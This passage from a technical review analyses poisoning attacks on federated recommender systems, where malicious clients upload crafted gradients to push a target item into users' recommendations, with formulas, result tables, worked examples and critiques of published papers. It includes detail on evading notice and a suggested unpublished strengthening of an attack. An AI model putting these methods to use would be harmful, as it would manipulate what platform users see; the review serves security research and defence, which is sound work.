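where r_T is the target's score, r_j is a competitor's score, and C is the set of competitors. This set contains the synthetic user's current recommendations and a group of rival items, meaning items whose embeddings are similar to the target's and whose scores are fairly high. If the target were an obscure animated film, the rivals might be better-known animated films. The client uploads the gradient for the target's row and for the shared network, and sends zeros for every other item, to limit side effects.

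On MovieLens-1M, PSMU used six malicious clients (0.1%) to get the target item into the top five of every eligible user of federated NCF within three rounds of the attack starting. A-hum reached 23% of eligible users in the same test. Three clients were enough for PSMU to reach every eligible user, and two were enough against a federated version of LightGCN, a recommender that combines the embeddings of connected users and items. On the Amazon music data, with 16,566 users, PSMU needed twelve clients against NCF and four against LightGCN. Leaving out the rival items slowed the attack but did not stop it.

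These were the best results for small attacks in 2023, but they depend on a model that recommends popular items to nearly everyone. The paper also includes a defence, HiCS, which limits and delays changes to item embeddings.

### Finding popular items from the training process

PipAttack needed a list of popular items. Zhang and colleagues found that a malicious client can work out such a list from the models it receives. Many users train a popular item's embedding, and it goes on changing after the embeddings of obscure items have settled. Their attack, PIECK, compares successive copies of the embedding table and adds up how far each row has moved:

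$$\Delta_j = \lVert v_j^{\,r+1} - v_j^{\,r} \rVert_2$$

where *r* is the training round. The items with the largest totals are probably popular. Two comparisons are enough in practice. In a trial on MovieLens-100K without malicious clients, some obscure items were among the 50 fastest-moving in rounds 4 and 8, but few remained by round 20.

The attacker can use the list in two ways. The first version of PIECK turns the target's embedding towards those of the popular items, much as PipAttack does, by increasing their cosine similarity. It gives extra weight to less common types of popular item so that the target does not resemble only one genre.

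The second version treats the embeddings of popular items as if they were user vectors. It can do this because matrix factorisation pulls users' vectors and the embeddings of the items they chose towards each other, so a film that most people have watched ends up near many users. For 98% of MovieLens-100K users, ten mined items included at least one they had chosen. The attacker puts those items' vectors into the general loss in place of the real u_i and raises the target's score for them.

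When the attacker controlled 5% of clients on MovieLens-1M, the second version put the target item in the top ten for 98% of eligible users of a matrix factorisation recommender. The table gives this share for each attack in the same tests.

| Attack (MovieLens-1M, 5% of clients) | Matrix factorisation | NCF |
|---|---|---|
| FedRecAttack, without public interactions | 0% | 0% |
| PipAttack, without popularity data | 17% | 100% |
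| A-ra | 0% | 100% |
| A-hum | 13% | 100% |
| PIECK, target aligned with popular items | 90% | 100% |
| PIECK, popular items in place of users | 98% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues withheld the outside knowledge that FedRecAttack and PipAttack were designed to use, so the table compares the attacks without it rather than at their best. The table also shows that success against NCF proves little, since with about 300 malicious clients every attack except FedRecAttack reached all NCF users, while results on matrix factorisation ranged from 0% to 98%.

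Although they are described differently, both versions of PIECK pull the target towards popular items in a dot-product model. The first version uses cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. The second can also lengthen the target's embedding, which raises its score when the direction is favourable. This may contribute to the second version's advantage. Zhang and colleagues give another explanation, which is that general popularity counts for less as training makes recommendations more personal, so exposure under the first version falls over time.

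Both versions depend on the mined items being popular. When the first version mined 50 items and the second mined 250, the lists included some unpopular items and the attack became markedly weaker. The paper also proposes a defence in which honest clients add two terms to their training loss.

### Promoting an item to a chosen group

An attacker may want to influence only some users. A seller of health supplements, for example, might want to reach older people without attracting attention elsewhere. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) develops an attack for this purpose and tests it on NCF. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) uses the same name for an unrelated, untargeted attack that exploits the fact that only some clients update each item's embedding.

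In the subgroup attack, the attacker chooses a few items that identify the intended audience, such as medications and walking sticks. The audience is everyone who has interacted with all of these items. The attacker does not know who these people are, so each malicious client creates two types of synthetic user. One type has interacted with the identifying items but not the target item, and the other has interacted with random items. The client then raises the target item's score for the first type and lowers it for the second.

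This basic version reached nobody on either MovieLens-1M or Steam. Real groups overlap, since younger people also buy medication, and the two goals pull the target's embedding in conflicting directions. Yan and colleagues added four refinements:

- The attack pushes the vectors of the two types of synthetic user apart until they are a set distance from each other.
- It expands the list of identifying items with others that have similar embeddings.
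- It moves the target's embedding towards those items, as PipAttack does with popular ones.
- It changes the weight of the two goals during training, according to how the target ranks for each type of synthetic user.

Without the last refinement, the share of target users whose top five recommendations included the item fell from 100% to 28% on MovieLens-1M and to zero on Steam.

Yan and colleagues also ran the earlier attacks with very few malicious clients, using 0.1% on MovieLens-1M (six clients) and 0.2% on Steam (seven or eight). The table shows the share of users inside and outside the chosen group who had the target in their top five.

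| Attack (NCF) | MovieLens-1M, inside | MovieLens-1M, outside | Steam, inside | Steam, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRecAttack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PipAttack | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A-hum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.6% |
| PSMU | 100% | 32% | 1.6% | 0% |
| PIECK, aligned with popular items | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PIECK, popular items in place of users | 100% | 58% | 28% | 0.3% |
| Subgroup attack | 100% | 3.8% | 100% | 6.3% |

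These figures change some of the older conclusions about the earlier attacks. PipAttack, which Yuan and colleagues criticised for needing more than 10% of clients, reached every user on MovieLens-1M with six clients. PSMU reached every user in its original tests with the same number, but here it reached only about a third of the users outside the group. This may be partly because Yan and colleagues steered earlier attacks with the identifying items, at least in their preliminary tests, so the versions in the table may differ from the published ones. The results on Steam vary just as much. No attack in the table starts to work at a fixed number of clients, and a result on one dataset is little help in predicting the result on another.

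These tests also included the attack from *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users*, which had little effect at this scale. It reached 10% of the group on MovieLens-1M and nobody on Steam.

The subgroup attack reduced recommendation accuracy less than attacks on all users did. On MovieLens-1M, HR@10 was 7.8% both with and without the subgroup attack, compared with 7.2% under PipAttack and A-hum. On Steam, the subgroup attack lowered HR@10 from 8.0% to 7.9%, while A-hum lowered it to 6.4%. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would be unlikely to notice the subgroup attack.

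The attack is less selective than its percentages make it look, because the target groups were small. The Steam percentages for the target group, including those from the tests of individual refinements, are all consistent with a group of 61 eligible users. The attack also reached 6.3% of users outside the group, which would be about 230 people, nearly four times as many as the attacker wanted to reach. In the top ten, that share rises to 58%, or more than 2,000 people.

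## Why these attacks weaken on sequential models

Qin and colleagues tested two of these attacks, Explicit Boosting and a modified version of A-ra, on federated versions of SASRec and BERT4Rec. Explicit Boosting raises the target item's score for the malicious clients themselves, while the original A-ra raises it for randomly drawn user vectors. In these tests, both attacks moved the target item up the ranking for many users but almost never into the top five.

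| Model and dataset | Malicious clients | Attack | ER@5 | ER@10 | ER@20 | ER@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | 0.1% (6) | Explicit Boosting | 0.0023 | 0.0161 | 0.1068 | 0.2916 |
| | | A-ra | 0.0028 | 0.1062 | 0.1111 | 0.3031 |
| SASRec, Steam | 0.1% (4) | Explicit Boosting | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0144 | 0.1148 |
| | | A-ra | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0160 | 0.1156 |
| BERT4Rec, MovieLens-1M | 1% (60) | Explicit Boosting | 0.0018 | 0.0086 | 0.0526 | 0.1879 |
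| | | A-ra | 0.0012 | 0.0084 | 0.0553 | 0.1930 |
| BERT4Rec, Steam | 1% (about 38) | Explicit Boosting | 0 | 0 | 0.0037 | 0.1423 |
| | | A-ra | 0 | 0 | 0.0035 | 0.1335 |

On MovieLens-1M, six clients using Explicit Boosting put the target film in the top 30 for 29% of SASRec users, compared with at most 0.2% without an attack and 3% expected by chance. These rankings used a shortened test list of 1,001 films, whose top 30 corresponds to roughly the top 111 in the full catalogue. The target appeared in the top five for only 0.23% of users, less than the 0.5% expected by chance. The attack therefore brought an obscure film close to the top of many lists, but not into the places that people would see.

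A-ra's ER@10 of 0.1062 for SASRec on MovieLens-1M is probably a misprint, although it appears in both versions of the paper. If it were correct, the target would have ranked sixth to tenth for about 10% of users, eleventh to twentieth for only 0.5%, and 21st to 30th for 19%. No other row has a gap like this. Swapping the first two decimal digits gives 0.0162, almost the same as the 0.0161 for Explicit Boosting.

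Apart from that figure, the two attacks have similar results in every test, probably because they are nearly the same attack. Qin and colleagues removed the step in which A-ra draws random user vectors, since sequential models use interaction histories instead. Without that step, each malicious client presumably raises the target's score for its own history, as in Explicit Boosting. The table is therefore weaker evidence about earlier attacks in general than the failure of two unrelated attacks would be.

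Qin and colleagues suggest several reasons for these results, but their experiments provide some data on only one, the small number of malicious clients.

### No stored user vector

Sequential models store no user vectors for an attacker to estimate, but this cannot explain why Explicit Boosting weakens, since that attack uses only the malicious clients' own vectors. Attackers also have a good substitute for stored vectors, because they can run the shared encoder on any real or invented history to get the representation the model would compute for a user with that history.

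The original A-ra might have done badly on SASRec for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues argue in their PIECK paper that A-ra succeeds by changing the learned function that NCF uses to combine user and item vectors. Matrix factorisation uses a fixed dot product instead, and A-ra failed against it. SASRec also computes its final scores with a dot product. If an attacker replaced the model's summaries with random vectors, the effects of those vectors on the target would largely cancel out, as they do in matrix factorisation. Using real histories instead may therefore have made A-ra stronger on SASRec.

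### A score that depends on order and context

In the 2024 version of their paper, Qin and colleagues blame the "complexity and temporal nature" of sequential models for making targeted attacks difficult. SASRec's scoring formula shows how this could happen. With the encoder's parameters θ written in, the target's score for a user *u* with the history x_u is

$$r_u = F(x_u;\theta)\cdot M_T$$

The attacker can raise the score by changing the target's row M_T, the encoder or both. The summary F also depends on the rows of the items in the history, but the derivation below leaves those out.

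Suppose a malicious client *m* minimises −log p_m, where p_m is the probability that the model gives the target for that client's own history. The target's row then moves towards the client's summary F_m, as it does with a fake history. The encoder also changes, by

$$\Delta\theta = \epsilon(1-p_m)\,J_m^{\top}M_T$$

Here J_m is the matrix of the derivatives of F_m with respect to θ, and ε is the step size multiplied by the client's weight in the average. For a small step, the target's score for a real user changes by approximately

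$$\Delta r_u \approx \epsilon(1-p_m)\left[F_u\cdot F_m + (J_u^{\top}M_T)\cdot(J_m^{\top}M_T)\right]$$

As with a fake history, the product F_u · F_m is large for users whose summaries are similar to the malicious client's. The other product is large when an encoder change that raises the target's score for the malicious client also raises it for the real user. In matrix factorisation, Explicit Boosting has only the equivalent of F_u · F_m, with stored user vectors in place of the summaries. In a sequential model, the attacker can therefore also raise the score through the encoder.

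The attack can also be less effective because a user's summary depends on the order of their history. Suppose the malicious client's summary is (0.8, 0.6). A user who watched *The Godfather* and then two animated films might have the summary (0.6, 0.8), but reversing the order might change it to (0.8, −0.6). The dot product with the malicious client's summary is 0.96 in the original order and 0.28 in the reversed order. In matrix factorisation, the user would have the same vector in either order, so the attack would have the same effect.

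Order would thus weaken Explicit Boosting if users' summaries in SASRec point in more varied directions than user vectors do in matrix factorisation. Qin and colleagues did not measure this. They also did not test the attacks with the embedding or encoder gradient alone, which would show how much each contributes. The encoder's contribution may be small, because every honest client also updates the encoder in every round, while most send no update for the target's row. The encoder's contribution also grows with the square of M_T's length, so it adds little while the target's row is short.

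### Noisy feedback

In the 2025 version, Qin and colleagues no longer mention complexity and order as a difficulty and instead point to noise in implicit feedback. Implicit feedback, such as views and purchases, shows what people chose but not whether they liked it. A model trained on such data has to cope with many misleading examples, so it may also tolerate some malicious ones. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings*, had already given this as one reason recommenders are hard to attack. Neither group tested this explanation, for example by comparing attacks on data with more and less noise.

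Noise alone cannot explain why sequential models would be harder to attack than other models. Rong and colleagues converted the same MovieLens-1M ratings into implicit feedback before attacking NCF, and A-ra still succeeded with 30 malicious clients. Sequential models might tolerate the same noise better, but that would be an effect of their design and would need a separate test.

### Too few malicious clients

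Qin and colleagues also write that the two attacks probably failed because there were so few malicious clients. For Explicit Boosting, evidence from non-sequential systems supports this. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it as part of PipAttack, warned that it needs a relatively large number of malicious users because honest uploads dilute its effect. They tested it with 5% to 40% of users malicious, at least 50 times the share in the SASRec tests. When Rong and colleagues tried it on NCF with 0.5% malicious clients on MovieLens-1M, it had only a slight effect, which faded in the second half of training. Explicit Boosting was thus weak on a non-sequential model even with five times the share of malicious clients, so its results on SASRec can be explained without a cause specific to sequential models.

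With six malicious clients on MovieLens-1M, the original A-ra put the target in the top ten for nearly all eligible NCF users at its peak, and for 59% at the end of training. The modified A-ra did far worse on SASRec with the same number of clients, even though Qin and colleagues used shorter candidate lists. But the tests also differed in the attack, the way the model combines vectors and the size of the embeddings (8 numbers in NCF and 64 in SASRec). Any of these differences, as well as the use of sequences, could explain the gap.

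Qin and colleagues tested each of the two attacks with only one share of malicious clients per model when there was no defence. They varied the share only under mixed-RFA, a defence that combines clients' uploads more robustly. On Steam, raising the share from 0.15% to 0.2%, or by about two clients, increased SASRec's ER@30 from 0.005 to about 0.10 for both attacks. This suggests that a few more clients can make a large difference, although ER@30 on MovieLens-1M was still no higher than 0.001 at 0.2%. Because mixed-RFA suppresses the attacks, these results do not show how many malicious clients the attacks would need under ordinary averaging.

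The number of clients also cannot fully explain why these attacks weaken. The two-part attack reached most SASRec users on both datasets with the same six and four clients, so a method better suited to the model can succeed with that many.

A calculation by Zhang and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. Malicious clients are a small share of all clients but a larger share of those that update the target's row, because an honest client updates it only when its training data include the target. If *a* is the malicious share of all clients and *q* is the chance that an honest client updates the row, the malicious share of the clients that update it is

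$$\frac{a}{a+(1-a)\,q}$$

Suppose each honest client samples one unchosen item for every item in its history. On MovieLens-1M, roughly 200 to 300 honest clients would then sample an obscure target in a given round, so the six malicious clients would make up 2% or 3% of those updating its row. On Steam, where histories are shorter and the catalogue is larger, about 23 honest clients would sample it, and the four malicious clients would make up about 15%. Explicit Boosting still did worse on Steam, where its ER@30 for SASRec was 0.11, compared with 0.29 on MovieLens-1M. This suggests that opposition from honest clients is not the main problem.

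The calculation leaves out the speed of the attack. A server that averages over all clients divides each upload by thousands, even if few others update the same row. The target's row may not have moved far enough in 30 rounds.

### Comparing sequential and non-sequential models directly

No experiment has yet run the same targeted attack on a sequential and a non-sequential model with the same data, number of malicious clients and training procedure. Qin and colleagues tested only sequential models. Yu and colleagues did run such a comparison, on matrix factorisation and SASRec, but with untargeted attacks. They used 1% malicious clients and averaged the results over five runs.

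ClusterAttack pulls item embeddings into a few dense clusters so that the model can no longer rank the items within a cluster properly. The table shows how much of its HR@5 each model lost. Gowalla is a dataset of check-ins by users of a location-sharing site.

| Loss of HR@5 under ClusterAttack | Matrix factorisation | SASRec |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 31% | 39% |
| Gowalla | 34% | 32% |

SASRec lost more accuracy than matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M and slightly less on Gowalla. Three weaker attacks also did more damage to SASRec than to matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M, and about the same or slightly less on Gowalla. These results give no sign that SASRec is more robust in general.

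The ClusterAttack results are less informative about targeted attacks, since ClusterAttack does not need to find a direction that appeals to particular users. The federated set-up may differ too. Yu and colleagues write that clients keep the part of the model that infers a user's interests and upload only the gradients for the rest. In SASRec, that part would be the encoder, but clients share the encoder in the system that Qin and colleagues attacked.

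Yu and colleagues' results also add to the doubts about how well Qin and colleagues trained their models. Yu and colleagues' federated SASRec ranked the true next film in the top five of the whole MovieLens-1M catalogue for 10.8% of users. The federated SASRec that Qin and colleagues attacked scored only 10.6% on a much easier test. Yu and colleagues trained for up to 6,000 rounds with 50 clients in each, while Qin and colleagues trained for at most 30 rounds with every client. The published results do not show whether longer training would have given Explicit Boosting time to bring the target into the top five or allowed honest clients to push it back down.

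### Stronger attacks left out

Qin and colleagues assumed an attacker with no outside knowledge, so they left out FedRecAttack and the bandwagon attack and reduced PipAttack to Explicit Boosting. The comparison is fair under their threat model, but a real attacker may know more, so the results do not show that FedRecAttack, the bandwagon attack, or the full PipAttack is weak on sequential models.

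They also left out A-hum and PSMU, which need no outside knowledge and were more effective than A-ra on NCF with very few clients. PSMU would be easy to adapt, because an attacker can create a synthetic user for SASRec by inventing a history and running the encoder on it. PIECK (2025) could also find popular items in a federated sequential recommender, because clients receive successive copies of the embedding table. In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Sequential Recommendation with Sparse and Poisoned Data*, Nguyen et al. (2026) choose A-hum and PSMU as strong attacks for testing a defence on sequential models, but their preprint gives no exposure figures for either.

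## An attack built for sequences: item substitution and a contrastive gradient

Like Explicit Boosting and the modified A-ra, Qin and colleagues' two-part attack raises the target item's score for each malicious client's own history. But the client first replaces one item in the history so that the target looks like a more natural next choice. It also computes a second loss that moves the target's embedding towards those of the items in the history.

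In each round, a malicious client does the following:

1. It receives the current model from the server.
2. It replaces one item in its history.
3. It runs the model on the altered history and computes the attack loss, which falls as the target's score rises.
4. It computes the contrastive loss, which falls as the target's embedding becomes more similar to those of the history items and less similar to those of randomly drawn items.
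5. It adds the two losses and computes the gradient of the sum.
6. It uploads the result, as an honest client would.

The honest and malicious clients together train the shared model on

$$\sum_{u} L_u + \alpha\,\tilde{L}$$

where L_u is the ordinary loss of honest user *u*, L̃ is the attacker's loss and α is the weight of the attack. Qin and colleagues take this formula from Rong and colleagues, who point out that an attacker can adjust α by changing the learning rate on the malicious clients. Neither version of the paper on the two-part attack gives a value for α, which makes some of its comparisons hard to interpret.

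### Finding a replacement

Testing every MovieLens-1M film in every position of an average history would take about 615,000 runs of the model, but the attack uses a gradient to reduce this to nine.

The client first runs the model on its real history and computes a cross-entropy loss with the target as the correct next item. This loss is high when the model scores other items above the target. The client then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at each position in the history. It replaces the item at the position with the largest gradient norm, because a small change there would affect the loss most.

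To find a replacement, the client changes that item's embedding e_i by the sign of its gradient:

$$e_i' = e_i - \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{e_i} L_{ce})$$

The attack changes every number in the embedding by 1, in the direction that lowers the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, which researchers also use to alter an image's pixels so that a classifier mislabels it. Unlike a pixel, which can take almost any value, an entry in a history must be a real item, and the new vector e_i′ usually doesn't correspond to one.

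The client therefore ranks the catalogue by cosine similarity to e_i′, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Candidates must also have a minimum similarity to the original item. The client puts each of the nine best candidates into the history in turn, runs the model, and keeps the one that gives the target the highest score.

The sign step is large, with a length of 8 when each item has 64 numbers. If the original embedding is much shorter than that, e_i′ depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient, and only the minimum similarity requirement keeps the replacement similar to the original item. Qin and colleagues do not give a value for this minimum.

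The published algorithm sets the similarity of unsuitable items to zero instead of removing them, so some may be among the nine if too few items qualify. It also never compares the nine results with the target's score under the original history, so the client can end up with a replacement that makes the target less likely.

### A small example

Suppose each item is represented by two numbers, and the encoder is a weighted sum with fixed weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the latest item counts most. The example uses the logistic loss −log σ(r), where r is the target's score, both to find the replacement and to compute the attack gradient. Real encoders are not linear, and the cross-entropy loss used in the actual search also depends on the scores of other items.

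The history contains items with the embeddings (0.5, 0.2), (0.6, −0.2) and (1, 0), and the target is (0, 1). The encoder's summary is

$$F = 0.2\,(0.5, 0.2) + 0.3\,(0.6, -0.2) + 0.5\,(1, 0) = (0.78, -0.02)$$

and the target's score is F · (0, 1) = −0.02. The gradients for the three items have lengths of about 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so the client replaces the last item. The gradient there is (0, −0.25) and its sign is (0, −1), which moves the embedding from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

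Suppose the catalogue offers three candidates, and the minimum similarity to the original item is 0.5.

| Candidate | Similarity to (1, 1) | Similarity to the original | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The first candidate is closest to the ideal vector, but the second gives the target a higher score because its vector is longer. The client tests both and chooses the second, which changes the summary to (0.73, 0.23) and raises the target's score from −0.02 to 0.23.

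The third candidate would have raised the score to 0.43, but it is too different from the original item. Requiring similarity makes sense when a platform can inspect the altered history, but a federated server cannot, so the attacker may be weakening the attack unnecessarily. The limit of one replacement per history may be unnecessary for the same reason. Qin and colleagues present it as a sign of efficiency, but a malicious client could replace as many items as it liked.

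### Earlier versions of the method

The substitution method comes from research on centralised recommenders. In *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022) introduced choosing the position by gradient length, the sign step and the minimum similarity, which they set at 0.5. They took the candidate most similar to the perturbed embedding rather than testing several. Qin and colleagues follow these steps closely, but cite the paper only for its defence, adversarial training.

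*Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, which two of the same researchers published a year earlier, also tries several candidates. Its attack adds items to the end of a user's history, testing ten candidates for each added item and keeping the one that gives the target the highest score.

Both methods alter the input to an already trained model. In tests by Yue and colleagues on MovieLens-1M, replacing up to two films in each user's history raised the share of users with the target in their top ten from 16.5% to 36.0% for SASRec, and from 13.3% to 39.5% for BERT4Rec. The attacker had altered these same users' histories, so the results show that substitution can change what a model recommends to one person. The two-part attack, however, has to change recommendations for people whose histories the attacker cannot alter.

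To poison the training data instead, the 2021 researchers reversed the search. They filled the fake histories with items whose embeddings were least similar to the perturbed one and put the target between them. This was meant to teach the model that the target can follow even seemingly unrelated items. CREAT also rewards edits that place the target among dissimilar items. The two-part attack also acts through training, but it uses the kind of replacement designed for a model that is already trained.

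*Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists three weaknesses of the gradient method. A single step may stop short of the best embedding, the ideal embedding may match no real item, and a gradient from the current model does not show how the model will behave after training on the altered history. The nine trials in the two-part attack partly address the second weakness but not the third, because the client judges each candidate by the current model's score for its own history.

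Du and colleagues' alternative, INFAttack, estimates the effect of training directly. For each user, it considers adding every item in the catalogue to the end of the history, and estimates the resulting change in the attack loss as

$$-\nabla L_{atk}^{\top}\,(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\bigl(\nabla L(x') - \nabla L(x)\bigr)$$

The last bracket is the difference between the training gradients of the altered history x′ and the original history x. H describes the curvature of the training loss, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that makes the sum invertible. The formula estimates, without retraining the model, how far the altered history would shift it and how much that shift would help the target.

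For SASRec on MovieLens-1M, INFAttack put the target item in the top ten for 48.7% of users, compared with 35.3% for the method of Yue and colleagues and 13.5% without an attack. The comparison between the two attacks may not be fair, because INFAttack assumes that the recommender trains on the altered data, and Yue and colleagues' results may come from altering the input to a trained model. For SASRec on two other datasets, the figures that Du and colleagues report for Yue and colleagues' method are identical to those Yue and colleagues obtained that way.

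The two papers also report conflicting results for unpopular items, the most likely targets of a real attack. In Du and colleagues' tests on MovieLens-1M, gradient substitution raised SASRec's NDCG@10 for the least popular fifth of items only from 0.008 to 0.009. Yue and colleagues found an average rise of 0.057 across four models for the least popular third.

A federated attacker could use the idea behind INFAttack with little extra work. A malicious client could simulate one training step for each of its nine candidates and keep the candidate that most raised the target's score for the histories on the other malicious clients. No published attack on a federated sequential recommender does this.

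### The attack loss

Once it has altered its history, the malicious client treats the target as the correct next item. Its attack loss is binary cross-entropy with a label of 1:

$$L_{attack} = -\log \hat{y}_T(x')$$

Here ŷ_T(x′) is the probability the model assigns to the target given the altered history x′. The original A-ra averages the same loss over random user vectors.

As with a fake history, this loss moves the target's row by a multiple of (1 − p)F. Substitution changes both the probability p and the summary F. In the small example, it raises p from 0.495 to 0.557. A training step of size 1 moves the target by (0.39, −0.01) with the original history and by (0.32, 0.10) with the altered one. Substitution makes the gradient smaller, here by about 14%, because the altered history already favours the target and leaves the model less to learn.

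This weakening of the gradient is negligible while the model assigns the target a very low probability p. If substitution raises p from 0.001 to 0.01, the factor 1 − p falls only from 0.999 to 0.990. The weakening grows once the attack has begun to work and p is higher.

The change of direction may matter more. One real user has the summary (0.78, −0.02), like the client's original history, and another has (0.5, 0.6). Before the attack, their scores for the target are −0.02 and 0.6. The table shows how much one training step on the target's row raises each score.

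| User's summary | Score before | Gain with original history | Gain with altered history |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.78, −0.02) | −0.02 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Substitution strengthens the attack for the user who already leans towards the target and weakens it for the other user. A-hum does the opposite, concentrating on users who give the target a low score. It outperformed A-ra on NCF with very few malicious clients, which gives some reason to doubt that a favourable history is the best choice, although nobody has compared the two approaches on a sequential model.

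Substitution also changes the rows of other items, because the gradient reaches every item in the altered history through the encoder. In the example, the replacement's row moves from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.72), closer to the target. Any real user who has just chosen that item then gets a higher score for the target, whatever happens to the target's own row. The client repeats its search with each new model, so it can choose different replacements in different rounds and link the target to more items than the client's real history contains. This is a plausible advantage over Explicit Boosting, but Qin and colleagues did not measure it.

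### The contrastive loss

A contrastive loss trains a model to place one vector close to a chosen partner and further from a set of others. In the two-part attack, the vector is the target's embedding, *a*. Its partner is the average embedding of the items in the client's history, *p̄*. The others are the embeddings of 100 randomly drawn items that the client's user has not chosen, a number that Qin and colleagues give only in the 2025 version. The loss is

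$$L_{con} = -\log\frac{e^{s_{pos}}}{e^{s_{pos}} + \sum_{i=1}^{100} e^{s_i}}$$

where s_pos is the cosine similarity between *a* and *p̄*, and s_i is the cosine similarity between *a* and the *i*-th random item. The full loss is simply

$$L_{total} = L_{attack} + L_{con}$$

with no weight to balance the two terms.

In the small example, the average of the three original items is (0.7, 0), at right angles to the target at (0, 1), so the contrastive loss pulls the target sideways. If we leave out the random items, a step of size 0.5 moves the target to about (0.5, 1) and raises its score for the original history from −0.02 to 0.37.

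The algorithm averages the original history, not the altered one, so substitution does not affect this loss. The order of the items does not affect it either, because an average is the same in any order. Although the attack is designed for sequence models, only the attack loss uses the sequence.

Contrastive losses usually divide every similarity by a small number called the temperature, as Nguyen et al. do in the training of their defence. Qin and colleagues leave it out, which limits how far the loss can fall. If all similarities are zero, the loss is log 101, or about 4.62. If the target points exactly the same way as the history's average and is unrelated to the random items, the loss is still log(1 + 100e⁻¹), or about 3.63. Even in the most extreme case, with a similarity of 1 to the average and −1 to every random item, it is

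$$\log(1 + 100\,e^{-2}) \approx 2.68$$

With a temperature of 0.1, by contrast, the loss would fall from the same 4.62 to about 0.005 once the target matched the average and was unrelated to the random items.

This high minimum does not necessarily weaken the attack, because the slope of the contrastive loss moves the target. The slope with respect to s_pos hardly changes, from −0.99 when all similarities are zero to −0.93 at the minimum, so the loss keeps pulling the target towards the history at nearly full strength throughout training. The gradient of the attack loss, however, shrinks as p approaches 1. Once the model has learned to recommend the target to the malicious clients, the contrastive loss may supply most of what they upload.

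Without a temperature, the loss also treats the random items almost equally. An item with a similarity of 0.5 to the target counts only 1.6 times as much as one with a similarity of zero. At a temperature of 0.1, it would count about 148 times as much. The loss therefore mostly pulls the target towards the average of the history and pushes it away from the average of the random items.

This may indirectly make the target resemble popular items. Popular films appear in many histories, so a real user's history contains far more of them than a random draw from the catalogue does. The contrastive loss therefore probably moves the target towards popular films and away from obscure ones, much as PIECK does, but without the attacker having to identify which films are popular.

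The alignment step in Yan and colleagues' non-sequential subgroup attack is a closer parallel. It moves the target towards items that identify the intended audience. Yan and colleagues compute the target's similarity to each of these items and then average the results, whereas Qin and colleagues average the item embeddings first, which gives items with longer embeddings more influence. Yan and colleagues also give the alignment term an adjustable weight.

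The contrastive loss has two limits that the attack loss does not share. It depends only on the embedding table, so it sends no gradient to the encoder. It also changes the direction of the target's embedding but hardly its length, as the gradient of the cosine similarity shows:

$$\frac{\partial s_{pos}}{\partial a} = \frac{1}{\lVert a\rVert}\left(\frac{\bar{p}}{\lVert \bar{p}\rVert} - s_{pos}\,\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert}\right)$$

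This vector is always perpendicular to *a*, so a small step turns the embedding without lengthening it. Since SASRec's dot product also depends on length, an obscure item with a short embedding will score close to zero whatever its direction, and many other items will rank above it. The attack loss can both turn and lengthen the embedding.

### Testing the parts separately

In an ablation test, Qin and colleagues compared the full attack with two partial versions, one using only the contrastive loss and the other using only substitution and the attack loss. For this test, they used half the share of malicious clients that they used in their main SASRec tests and a fifth of the share in their main BERT4Rec tests. The table gives the 2024 figures, with the 2025 figures in brackets where they differ.

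| Model and dataset | Malicious clients | Parts used | ER@5 | ER@10 | ER@20 | ER@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | 0.05% (3) | Contrastive loss | 0 (0.0005) | 0 (0.0017) | 0 (0.0132) | 0 (0.0257) |
| | | Substitution and attack loss | 0.7661 (0.5661) | 0.9396 (0.7396) | 1 (0.9653) | 1 |
| | | All | 0.9701 | 0.9851 | 1 | 1 |
| SASRec, Steam | 0.05% (2) | Contrastive loss | 0 | 0 | 0 (0.0006) | 0 (0.0015) |
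| | | Substitution and attack loss | 0 | 0.0013 | 0.0184 | 0.1010 |
| | | All | 0.0011 | 0.0117 | 0.2950 | 0.8311 |
| BERT4Rec, MovieLens-1M | 0.2% (12) | Contrastive loss | 0 | 0 (0.0002) | 0 (0.0011) | 0 (0.0158) |
| | | Substitution and attack loss | 0.0978 | 0.4081 | 0.9644 | 1 |
| | | All | 0.1152 | 0.4518 | 0.9767 | 1 |
| BERT4Rec, Steam | 0.2% (7 or 8) | Contrastive loss | 0 | 0 (0.0008) | 0 (0.0012) | 0.0003 (0.0153) |
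| | | Substitution and attack loss | 0.0037 | 0.1276 | 0.9233 (0.7233) | 0.9997 |
| | | All | 0.0059 | 0.1492 (0.2492) | 0.9379 | 1 |

The contrastive loss achieves almost nothing by itself. Its best ER@30 is 0.0257, below the 0.03 expected by chance. This may be partly because few clients are malicious. In Yan and colleagues' tests on NCF, the version of PIECK that aligns the target with popular items also failed to get the target recommended to any user when similarly few clients were malicious.

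Substitution and the attack loss account for most of the attack's effect on MovieLens-1M, and also on Steam with BERT4Rec. For BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M, the contrastive loss adds less than two percentage points to ER@5 and about four to ER@10.

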